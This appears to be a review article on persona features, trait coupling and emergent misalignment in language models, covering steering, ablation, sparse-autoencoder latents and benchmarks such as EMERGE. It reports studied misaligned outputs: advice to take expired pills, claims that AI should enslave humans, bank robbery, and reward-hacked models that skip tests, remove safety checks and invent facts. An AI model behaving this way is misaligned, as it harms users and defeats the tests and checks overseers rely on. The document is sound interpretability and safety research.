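# Persona features in language models as evidence about why traits move together

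## Trait coupling, activation directions and three possible explanations

A persona feature is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that researchers interpret as representing a kind of character. When they strengthen or weaken the pattern, several aspects of the model's behavior change at once, such as how rude it is and how often it lies.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It first learns this from a huge body of mostly human writing, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller sets of chosen examples to turn it into an assistant or fit it to a task. Fine-tuning often also changes behavior that the examples don't cover. One possible explanation is that the model has learned from human writing what kinds of people there are, so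 training that makes it resemble one kind of person in one respect makes it resemble that kind in others. Another is that traits that change together have separate causes inside the network that happen to be linked. Persona features are useful evidence about why this happens, and the answer matters to developers because it affects which side effects they should test for after fine-tuning.

### Traits that move together

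A trait is a stable tendency in a language model's behaviour, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), deception or rudeness. Researchers score traits from the model's responses, usually with a second model as judge. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which covers 240 traits, the judge rated each response from 0 (trait not expressed) to 100 (strongly expressed). These scores measure the model's output, so they don't establish what happens inside it.

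Trait coupling occurs when changing one trait of a model also changes another that nobody targeted. In people, warmth often goes with being less truthful, as when someone softens a hard truth or tells a white lie to keep a friend happy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this also happens in models. They rewrote the model's side of real conversations with people in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. Across four sets of factual questions, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user's message included a false belief.

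Fine-tuning can damage a model in many ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth itself caused the errors. The warm models kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests, except for one of the smaller models. When they fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. These results suggest that warmth reduces accuracy. They hypothesise that warm language and accommodating behaviour occur together in the human text from which models learn. The experiments measured only what the models wrote, so they did not test this explanation.

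*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) states the idea in a form that can be tested. Researchers fine-tune a model on a targeted behaviour and measure an untargeted one. They then repeat this with a model that lacks the earlier training that might have linked the two. If the untargeted behaviour appears only in the first model, the earlier training created the link.

### The insecure-code experiment

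Most of this work began with the finding of a much stranger coupling. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks...*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each response in the training set contained only code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning. The article appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, eleven months after the first preprint.

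As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new programming tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for expired pills that might make them feel woozy, and when asked for its philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, against 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares the 20% figure with a rate of 6% on a 48-question set that the experimenters had fixed in advance.

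Betley and colleagues use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It differs from the better-known effect of training a model to stop refusing. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but they did not give harmful advice in response to innocent questions. The models fine-tuned on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, yet gave bad answers to harmless ones.

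The control that most shaped later explanations kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it explicitly, for example to teach a class on security. Models fine-tuned on this data showed little of the broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's perceived intent in the training examples matters, as well as what it writes. This suggested an explanation based on characters, because a programmer who secretly adds a security hole to a stranger's software is a different sort of person from a teacher who writes the same code on request.

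There are two reasons for some caution about the control. First, the two datasets differ in their requests as well as their implied motives, and different requests change the model's weights differently whether or not motive plays a part. Second, the result has been hard to see in at least one smaller model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on both datasets. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the educational versions 4.5 to 8.0%, which is, if anything, the opposite of the expected pattern. A finer measurement, of how much the first training step raised the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones, did show a difference in the expected direction, but it was small and held for 69% of the groups of test prompts.

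Other experiments in the *Nature* article make some explanations less likely. GPT-4o developed emergent misalignment even when the fine-tuning data contained no code, only number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, with the instructions removed. A base model, which has been pretrained but not safety-trained, also gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on the insecure code, when the experimenters wrapped each question in a programming template. This counts against explaining the effect only as the erosion of earlier safety training, the kind of explanation that *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues for. Misalignment was stronger when the question's format resembled the training data, and asking for the answer as Python code was enough to increase it. This is harder to explain in terms of characters, because one would not expect a person's malice to depend on the format of a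 question.

### Directions in activation space

Testing explanations of this kind means looking inside the model. For each token it processes, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. The most important of these is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum that begins as a vector encoding the token. Each layer reads from this vector and adds the results of its computations to it. These results come from attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and MLP blocks, which are groups of neurons that work on one token at a time. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the vector has 5,120 entries and passes through 48 layers.

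Everything enters the residual stream by addition, so an experimenter can add or subtract vectors too. Choosing which vector to add relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes as the claim that models encode features as linear subspaces of their activations. A direction is a line in activation space along which some property varies, and a subspace is spanned by a small set of such lines. If sycophancy has a direction, moving the residual stream along it should make the response more or less sycophantic.

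Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out the usual way of finding a direction for a trait. A language model writes pairs of instructions, some that encourage the trait and some that suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both, and the experimenter averages its activations over each set of responses and subtracts:

v = (mean activation when the trait shows) − (mean activation when it does not)

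The result, v, is a persona vector. Despite the name, it belongs to a single trait. With v in hand one can steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream h while the model writes:

h' = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. In Lambert's illustration with an "evil" vector, a model at α = 0.5 gives slightly less ethical advice but is otherwise helpful, while at α = 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

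The opposite operation is ablation, which deletes whatever the stream contains along a direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for a direction r of length 1:

h' = h − (h · r)r

The product h · r measures how far h extends along r, so the subtraction removes the part of h along r and leaves the part perpendicular to r unchanged. For example, if the residual stream had two numbers, with h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), ablation would give (0, 4), and steering along r with α = 2 would give (5, 4). Ablating a subspace means repeating the subtraction for each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it.

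These interventions matter because detecting a trait from the activations shows only a correlation. If adding v produces the trait, the direction can cause it, but this doesn't show that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use. Ablation is a better, though not conclusive, test of that.

Fine-tuning, unlike steering, changes the model's weights. Many of the experiments use a cheap form of it, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In the layout that *BaLoRA* (2026) uses, with simpler letters, a layer that used to compute Wx now computes

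y = Wx + BAx

where W is the frozen matrix, of size k × d, and the trainable matrices A (r × d) and B (k × r) share a narrow inner dimension r, the rank. For a square matrix with 5,120 rows, W holds about 26 million numbers, and a rank-32 addition holds about 330,000. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports cutting the number of trainable parameters of GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000.

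The rank also limits what fine-tuning can do. At rank 1, B is a single column, so the addition always lies along one line, and the input determines only how far along it. Where the layer writes into the residual stream, this amounts to steering with an α that varies from token to token. Betley and colleagues cite follow-up work in which a single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce emergent misalignment. A rank-1 change can therefore alter many behaviours, but this does not show that they share a cause later in the model.

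Persona vectors require the researcher to name a trait first. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts from the activations alone. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector h as a combination of a few items from a long list, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives its two steps as

z = f(W_e h + b_e)  and  ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

The code z has far more entries than h, but training penalises the SAE for using many of them at once and for making the reconstruction ĥ differ from h. Each entry of z is called a latent and has its own direction, a column of W_d. Once the SAE is trained, researchers label a latent by examining the texts that activate it most or by steering with its direction. In this way they found a "toxic persona" latent that activates more strongly after the model is trained on insecure code. However, *Sparse Transformer*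 (2026) argues that without knowing a model's true features, nobody can verify that a latent is one of them rather than an artefact of the reconstruction.

### Three accounts of why traits move together

The character account puts one thing in the middle of the causal chain:

training examples → representation of a kind of person → all the traits of that person

On this view, the model learned from human text that certain traits go together. Fine-tuning on one of them changes the model's representation of who is speaking, which shifts the other traits too. One version is the persona selection model, which Hahm and colleagues used as a starting point for their own hypothesis. Nadaf describes a similar account, the inference account, in which bad advice in the training data is evidence about its author. This account fits the educational control, where the user's request already explains the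 bad code, so there is no reason to infer a bad author.

The separate-circuits account has no person in it:

training examples → mechanism A → trait A
training examples, or a leak from mechanism A → mechanism B → trait B

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a circuit as connecting features through the components that do the computing. In this explanation, each trait has its own circuit, and traits are coupled by accident, through the model's wiring or its training. There are good reasons to expect some accidental couplings. Elhage and colleagues point out that many more neurons and heads write to the residual stream than the stream has dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for interference. In Nadaf's accumulation account, which concerns training, the weight changes that serve the narrow task happen to lie partly in directions that also govern unrelated behaviour.

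The mixed account keeps both:

training examples → representation of a kind of person → mechanisms A, B and C → traits A, B and C

The character representation selects behaviors, and separate mechanisms carry them out. Similarly, an actor cast as a swindler needs one skill to flatter and another to forge a signature, and may have only one of them.

The accounts lead to different expectations on five points.

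| Question | Character account | Separate-circuits account | Mixed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which traits move together? | Those that go together in people or in writing about people | Those whose mechanisms overlap, or that the same examples happen to strengthen | Mostly human-like sets, with gaps and extras |
| What happens when one shared direction is gone? | All the coupled traits fall | Traits that use that direction fall; the others stay | The coupling breaks, but each trait remains available by another route |
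| Which components are involved? | The same ones for every trait in the set | Different ones for each trait | Shared ones for selection, separate ones for execution |
| When does the coupling appear? | In pretraining, as the model learns about people | Whenever the overlap arises, often only in fine-tuning | The character in pretraining; its links to particular behaviours may change later |
| Are there couplings that no human character shows? | Hardly any | Many | Some, with their source in the separate mechanisms |

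None of these tests is conclusive by itself. Ablation can remove every bad trait because it damages the model in general, so researchers compare it with ablating a random subspace of the same size. Even when ablation passes this control, the result could reflect one character or several mechanisms that write along the same direction. Tracing components helps distinguish these explanations, but a single attention head can contribute to several features, so finding the same head behind two traits does not prove that they belong to one character.

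Timing is hard to interpret because a coupling can exist well before it appears in behaviour. In the *Nature* experiments on a 32-billion-parameter model, the insecure-code and secure-code versions began to diverge on measures of misalignment after about 40 training steps. This shows when the behaviour changed, but the link behind it could date from pretraining, as could an accidental overlap between two circuits. An early date for the link therefore counts only against versions of the separate-circuits account in which fine-tuning creates it.

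The last row of the table depends on what counts as a human counterpart. A coupling has none when the two traits go together neither in people nor in writing about people. Whether they go together in people can be measured. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) used prompts to push models towards one personality trait and divided the change in each of five other traits by the change in the target. It then compared these ratios with the corresponding slopes in a sample of 25,914 people. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between the two patterns (on a scale from −1 to 1) was 0.55 at the low end of the traits and −0.29 at the high end, where the changes in the other traits tended to go against the human pattern.

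That is suggestive, but models learn from text, which does not represent people accurately. Villains in novels are more consistently villainous than real criminals, and a model that learned its characters from fiction would show couplings between traits that questionnaires do not find in people. In an extreme case, Hahm and colleagues trained models on 1,000 invented documents about Ducky, a fictitious character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. This training alone did not make the models discourage friendships. But when the experimenters then fine-tuned the models only to explain science like a rubber duck, the models began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Across Ducky and two other invented characters, the behaviour that fine-tuning did not target rose from 0% of responses to between 23% and 93%. It stayed at 0% in models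 that were fine-tuned without first being trained on the documents. Fine-tuning on similar behaviours, such as explaining science like a teacher, produced it in at most 10% of responses.

The coupling fits the character account better than it first appears to, because it has a counterpart in writing even though no real person is like Ducky. It also fits poorly with the simplest version of the separate-circuits account, in which the directions for the two behaviours overlap. The experimenters subtracted the friendship-discouraging direction from the rubber-duck vector and steered a model with what remained, and the model still discouraged friendships in up to 60% of its responses. To count against the character account, a coupling would have to join two traits that no text in the training data links, which is very hard to establish for models whose training data is undisclosed.

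## Behavioural profiles: which traits change together

To explain why traits move together, we first need to know which ones do, and how closely. Most experiments on emergent misalignment can't show this because they report only the share of a model's answers that a judge rates as misaligned. A model that has started to lie can have the same rate as one that has started to insult people. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) calls this a weakness and suggests measuring misaligned answers along separate axes, such as honesty and malice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately.

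### How EMERGE measures a change

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on each of 13 datasets, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. The datasets include the insecure code, wrong advice on subjects such as law and car repair, and answers that are deliberately sycophantic or made up. They tested the models on 3,202 prompts from existing benchmarks, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination, sycophancy and CBRN risk (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons).

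Their definition of emergent misalignment follows Hao and Andrews (2026). *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* examines answers that the usual judge had marked as misaligned and finds many that should not have been counted. A model trained on fiction answered a serious question about scuba diving with rambling prose. Another, trained on customer-service conversations, told a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, which Hao and Andrews attribute to ignorance. They reserve the term for a general shift in behaviour, excluding bad answers on the subject the model was trained on and answers to other questions that merely pick up that subject or style.

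EMERGE drops test prompts on any subject that the fine-tuning data covers. It also excludes from the average any behaviour that the dataset trains directly. Twelve of the 13 datasets have a matched control, a model fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers.

A model that already shows a behaviour 70% of the time can rise by at most 30 points, so Domingues and colleagues divide each rise by the room left for it:

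Δ_b = (r_b(M′) − r_b(M)) / (1 − r_b(M))

Here r_b is the rate of behaviour b, M is the model before fine-tuning and M′ is the model afterwards. A value of 0 means no change, 1 means the model now always shows the behaviour, and a negative value means the behaviour is less frequent than before. For example, a rise from 10% to 55% and a rise from 70% to 85% both give 0.5.

The table gives the average shifts, along with those of one model, Gemma-4-31B.

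| Behaviour | Bad data, all models | Control data, all models | Bad data, Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.425 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.014 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.232 | 0.002 | 0.066 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 | 0.046 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.032 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
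| CBRN risk | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.000 |

All eight behaviours became more common after training on bad answers, and hardly any did after training on good answers to the same prompts. The broad increase therefore depends on the answers being bad, not just on fine-tuning on a narrow subject.

### What a single rate misses

Domingues and colleagues also gave every fine-tuned model the eight questions behind the 20% figure for GPT-4o. The misalignment rate on these questions, which is the usual measure, was a fair guide to how much a model had changed. Its rank correlation with the average of the eight shifts was 0.84, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order.

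The rate is a worse guide to which behaviours have changed. It left 40.5% of the variance in the profiles unexplained. It accounted for 76 to 79% of the variance in anti-human sentiment, hallucination and abusive content, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The largest difference in each pair had a median of 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the same model was scored on different samples of prompts.

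Exact ties are most likely at a rate of zero, so in many of these pairs both models probably scored zero on the eight questions. Averaged over the eight models, for example, the insecure code scored 0.00 on these questions, through which it first became well known, but raised discrimination by 0.18. A dataset of wrong answers in mathematics also scored 0.00 and raised deception by 0.31. In earlier work on GPT-4o, different datasets also produced different kinds of misalignment.

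Models with high rates had more similar profiles, and those of the five with rates between 0.45 and 0.48 largely overlapped. One would expect this if strong fine-tuning always brought out the same bad character, but Domingues and colleagues point out that models with such high rates may have less room to differ.

Gemma-4-31B, which Google released in April 2026, is the clearest case of one behaviour changing without the rest. Its average shift is 0.079, but its deception shift is 0.425, more than six times its next largest shift. The deception prompts pressure the model to deny a fact that it learned in training or was just given.

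Part of this gap comes from the formula. Gemma-4-31B gave deceptive answers 70.3% of the time before fine-tuning, so an average rise of 12.3 percentage points was about two fifths of the largest rise possible. Anti-human sentiment rose by 6.6 points from a base rate of zero. Deception still rose most in percentage points, but only about twice as much as anti-human sentiment, which came second.

The high base rate also makes it less clear what these prompts measure. They come from the MASK benchmark. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on standards of evidence in this field, argues that MASK relies on role-play and so blurs deception with following instructions. If this is right, some of the rise in "deception" could be a greater willingness to play an assigned role.

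### How close the profiles come to a single factor

If one factor governed all eight behaviours, every profile would be the same list of numbers multiplied by a different amount:

Δ_b = g × w_b

where g is how strongly the fine-tuning changed the model and w_b is a fixed weight for each behaviour. Gemma-4-31B could not then show a typical rise in deception and almost no rise in hallucination.

To see how close the data come to this, Domingues and colleagues split the variation in the profiles into independent patterns. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the variance that the patterns account for, the effective number of dimensions is

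1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈²)

The participation ratio is 1 when a single pattern accounts for all the variance and 8 when the eight behaviours vary independently. It was 1.63, and shuffling the behaviour labels raised it to 7.38. The first pattern accounts for 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviours rise together in it. The second (9.8%) is mostly deception, and the third (4.1%) is mostly CBRN risk.

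This is weaker evidence for the character account than it seems. Before the calculation, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile, which removed the differences between datasets. The remaining variation is mainly in how the eight models respond to the same training data. The average shift was 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. If some models are easier to change than others, all eight behaviours will be strongly correlated, whatever mechanism produces each one.

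A common factor also appears across finished models from different companies. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 such models on 37 behaviours. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, though self-preservation was the notable exception. Companies that put more work into safety training may well improve most of these behaviours at once, so a common factor doesn't require a common mechanism inside any one model.

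### Raising one trait at a time

EMERGE covers only bad behaviours, so it can't show whether harmless traits are coupled too. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised 24 traits, including cooperation, risk-taking and spitefulness, one at a time in three models, and scored the models on all the others. They used four methods, including fine-tuning on 50 example answers and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the target trait.

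The side effects of fine-tuning on examples were similar across models, with a correlation of 0.71 between those in one model and those in the other two. They are therefore unlikely to be quirks of a single network, but the agreement could have other causes. Two of the models are versions of Qwen3.5-9B, and examples written to show one trait may also show others, which every model would then learn. Hunter and colleagues tried to prevent this overlap by scoring the example answers on the other traits and replacing questions that brought out more than one trait.

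Other results fit the character account less well. Side effects depended on the training method, with only a 0.42 correlation between those from fine-tuning on examples and those from reinforcement learning. The method should matter less if raising a trait simply selected a matching persona, so Hunter and colleagues count this result against the strong form of the persona selection model. Known correlations between traits in people also predicted the side effects only weakly, at 0.32. Training for cooperation made models less agreeable, less caring towards users and more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what would be expected from human psychology.

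The couplings were also often asymmetric. With fine-tuning on examples, the effect of trait A on trait B poorly predicted the effect of B on A (0.18). Characters could also produce this asymmetry, since most villains are rude but most rude people are not villains.

Across many runs, the models also shifted in characteristic ways that did not depend on which trait the experimenters raised. Hunter and colleagues call this drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, it moved the model back towards its base version. Drift can make two traits rise together even if they are not linked.

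### Doubts about the measurements

All of these profiles rely on language models to judge the answers. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers several times and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether scores exactly at the cut-off counted as misaligned. For a model trained on a legal dataset, the rate was 26.87% or 42.00%, depending only on whether a score of 30 counted as misaligned. Many studies also use about fifty questions or fewer.

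EMERGE reduces these problems by using more prompts, two judges, and scores that average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability a judge assigns to each. The order of the models hardly changed across 15 combinations of cut-offs. However, the judges agreed only moderately with a human annotator. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, both averaged about 0.6. Agreement was lowest for CBRN risk (0.30 for both judges) and deception (0.44 and 0.36), although each of these estimates uses only about 22 responses. These two behaviours also fit the common factor worst. Random judging errors would weaken their correlation with the other behaviours, so some of their apparent independence may be noise. Such errors would not explain why deception rose after bad data and fell after good data.

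A single label can also cover tendencies that change by different amounts. EMERGE's sycophancy prompts come in three sets. Fine-tuning increased the models' tendency to match a user's politics (0.248) and to accept a user's wrong answer (0.125). It had almost no effect on whether they abandoned a correct answer when the user asked if they were sure (0.005). Sycophancy may follow the common rate poorly because it is more than one trait.

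Lost ability is another possible explanation, since a model that has forgotten facts will seem to hallucinate more. Ministral-3-14B, which shifted most, also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests. Across all the fine-tuned models, though, the link between lost ability and the four behaviours with a reference answer was weak, with correlations no stronger than −0.27.

Any sufficiently odd data may have some of this effect, and that is harder to rule out. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on harmless answers with a scatological theme gave 4.52%. EMERGE's controls don't settle this, because their answers are ordinary as well as good. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also found that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to superficial features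 of the training data.

Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they can't tell how much a profile would change if they repeated the training. The 0.07 baseline for differences between profiles reflects only the choice of prompts, so some of the larger gaps between models with the same rate could also be due to chance.

The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may not mean that the model resists emergent misalignment, because it barely learned the bad behaviour in the first place. Even after training on made-up answers, it did not hallucinate more on the 23 test questions outside the subjects of that training. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the model's design may be responsible. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention. The other 48 use different components to carry information between tokens, and the LoRA adapters used in training did not reach those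 components.

### Why the profiles fit all three accounts

Behaviours in the profiles tend to rise together, with some exceptions, and each account can explain both the shared rise and the exceptions. On the character account, bad data makes the model resemble a bad person, and the kind of person depends on the data. A quack, for example, deceives patients but need not be a bigot. On the separate-circuits account, the shared rise reflects how easily training changes a particular model, and the exceptions reflect which mechanisms the data happened to strengthen. On the mixed account, a character raises all the behaviours, but some of the mechanisms that carry them out respond more than others.

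*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes another way for traits to increase together. When training rewards certain outputs, any trait that appears consistently in them becomes more common, even if the reward does not depend on it. Similarly, in natural selection, a feature can spread because it is correlated with others that help an animal reproduce. Traits can increase this way without the model representing a character, but they may also appear together in the outputs because the model represents them as belonging to one kind of person.

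Measuring more traits and using better judges would make the profiles more accurate, but this ambiguity would remain because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask researchers to use interventions, such as ablation, before claiming to know why a model behaves as it does.

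## Comparing models before and after fine-tuning with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can investigate why several traits changed at once by looking at what else changed inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a few SAE latents that became more active when fine-tuning made the model misaligned. Strengthening these latents made the original model misaligned too, and weakening them made the misaligned models behave better. They interpret several of the latents as characters that GPT-4o learned in pretraining, as the character account would predict.

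### From 2.1 million latents to ten

To make a range of misaligned models, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. In one example, a user gets nosebleeds after visits to the sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends spending more time there, and the subtly wrong one recommends taking aspirin first, which would make the bleeding worse.

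Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. For example, when a user needed money, a model trained on wrong car advice told them to rob a bank. The wrong answers had a similar effect on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests, which is more evidence that emergent misalignment isn't just eroded safety training.

Wang and colleagues tested the models on 44 prompts from the original work on emergent misalignment. Another model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how evil it was, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. They then looked for the cause of the misalignment with model diffing, which compares a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning.

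The researchers first trained an SAE on the residual stream at GPT-4o's middle layer. It has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active for each token. They used only the base model's activations on pretraining text, because they expected the relevant representations to form during pretraining.

Next, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts and computed how much each latent i had changed:

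Δ_i = (mean activation of i after fine-tuning) − (mean activation of i before)

They averaged this change over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, then ranked the latents by the average and kept the top 1,000. Each latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest average increase.

A latent can become more active without affecting behaviour, so they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 in turn. They began with a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of the activations, and picked the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment. Steering too hard makes a model incoherent, so for each of the 40 they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest one at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effect on misalignment.

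Finally, they labelled the ten by examining the texts that activate each one most and the tokens that its direction makes more likely.

| Latent | Label | Texts that activate it most | Rank on the training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech by morally questionable characters | 58 |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire recommending reckless or unethical schemes | 73 |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Reports of sarcastic remarks | 45 |
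| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | 47 |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic reversals of common sense | 795 |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction | Not in top 1,000 |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narrative of mixed genres | 573 |
| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down something important | 322 |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews | 316 |
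| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue | Not in top 1,000 |

The last column comes from a second ranking, for which Wang and colleagues used only examples from the fine-tuning data. They did this because the 44 prompts are likely to bring out misalignment, and a developer who doesn't yet know that a model misbehaves wouldn't have such prompts. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million latents.

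### The toxic persona and the sarcasm latents

Latent #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from people the context presents as morally questionable. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives three examples: two German servicemen in the Second World War joke about firing on a crowd, a character in Harry Potter fan fiction plots to trap Harry into marriage, and a man boasts about his method for seducing women.

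In conversations with chatbots, #10 is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character who ignores the rules, and others use a different pretext, such as historical research. If #10 represents a character, it should be more active on role-playing jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues tested this on 15,000 jailbreaks and 15,000 harmless prompts. A role-playing jailbreak activated #10 more than a harmless prompt did in 96% of comparisons, and more than another kind of jailbreak did in 93%.

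When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with feature #10, the model answered like a comically evil villain. Asked to design a religion, it proposed using fear and ritual sacrifice to keep followers obedient. They call #10 a persona feature because it seems to represent a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

The jailbreak test is the best evidence for this label, but all its role-playing jailbreaks ask for a transgressive character, and it included no requests for harmless ones, such as a kindly grandmother. The latent could therefore be responding to the detailed descriptions of rule-breaking in these prompts.

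Six of the other nine latents have some connection with sarcasm. Latent #89 is active throughout long passages of deliberately terrible advice, such as a mock yoga lesson that has the reader land on their neck. In chatbot conversations, #89, #31 and #55 are most active on instructions to be sarcastic and the answers to them. Their directions are more similar than those of random latents, but not identical.

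It makes sense that bad advice would activate these latents. People who write that one should never see a doctor are often joking, so a model trained on such answers could represent them as satire. But satire is a genre as well as something a certain kind of person writes. Several of the other labels, such as fan fiction and scathing reviews, also describe genres more naturally than characters. A genre can link traits too, since a spoof advice column is likely to be rude, reckless and wrong at once.

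### Steering in both directions

Adding latent #10 to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI, subtraction almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but removed less of it in the model trained on wrong legal advice. OpenAI calls steering a "blunt instrument" because some answers become incoherent or end abruptly at the strengths needed to cause misalignment.

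Steering shows that #10 can cause misalignment, but doesn't explain why training on wrong car advice would strengthen it. To investigate this, Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with #10 and measured the probability it assigned to the answers in each dataset. Steering made the wrong answers more probable in every advice dataset, and the correct answers less probable in almost all of them. Fine-tuning favors changes that make the training answers more probable, so strengthening #10 by itself helps the model learn the narrow task.

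In their version of the character account, fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a bad character because such a character is more likely to give those answers, and the character's other traits then appear too. The probability test supports the first part but can't show that #10 is a character, because any direction that made wrong answers more likely would pass, including one that linked several bad behaviours by accident.

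The increase in #10 also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. This is partly expected because Wang and colleagues had ranked the latents by their increase in nine of the misaligned models. More surprisingly, when good and bad data were mixed, #10 was clearly more active with only 5% bad data, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. The score rose above zero only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The internal change can therefore appear with much less bad data than it takes for the 44 prompts to detect any change.

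### Different latents for different behaviours

Wang and colleagues used a larger set of 179 prompts and measured several kinds of misbehaviour separately to see which traits each latent moves together. Steering with latent #10 made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm latent, #31, did increase them.

They found a similar split in models that had learned to cheat. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that pass tests dishonestly, for example by modifying or skipping the tests. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. The resulting model scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but #10 became more active and three other behaviours became more common:

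- giving confident answers to questions that required tools the model didn't have
- removing safety checks that got in the way of a goal
- inventing facts about events after its training data ended.

Steering with #10 increased the second and third behaviours but not the confident answers about tools. Those increased with a latent for characters who deceive each other, and a latent for descriptions of crimes had the largest effect on removing safety checks. Steering with #10 increased invented facts here but did not increase factual errors on the 179 prompts, so factual accuracy, like sycophancy in EMERGE, may be more than one trait.

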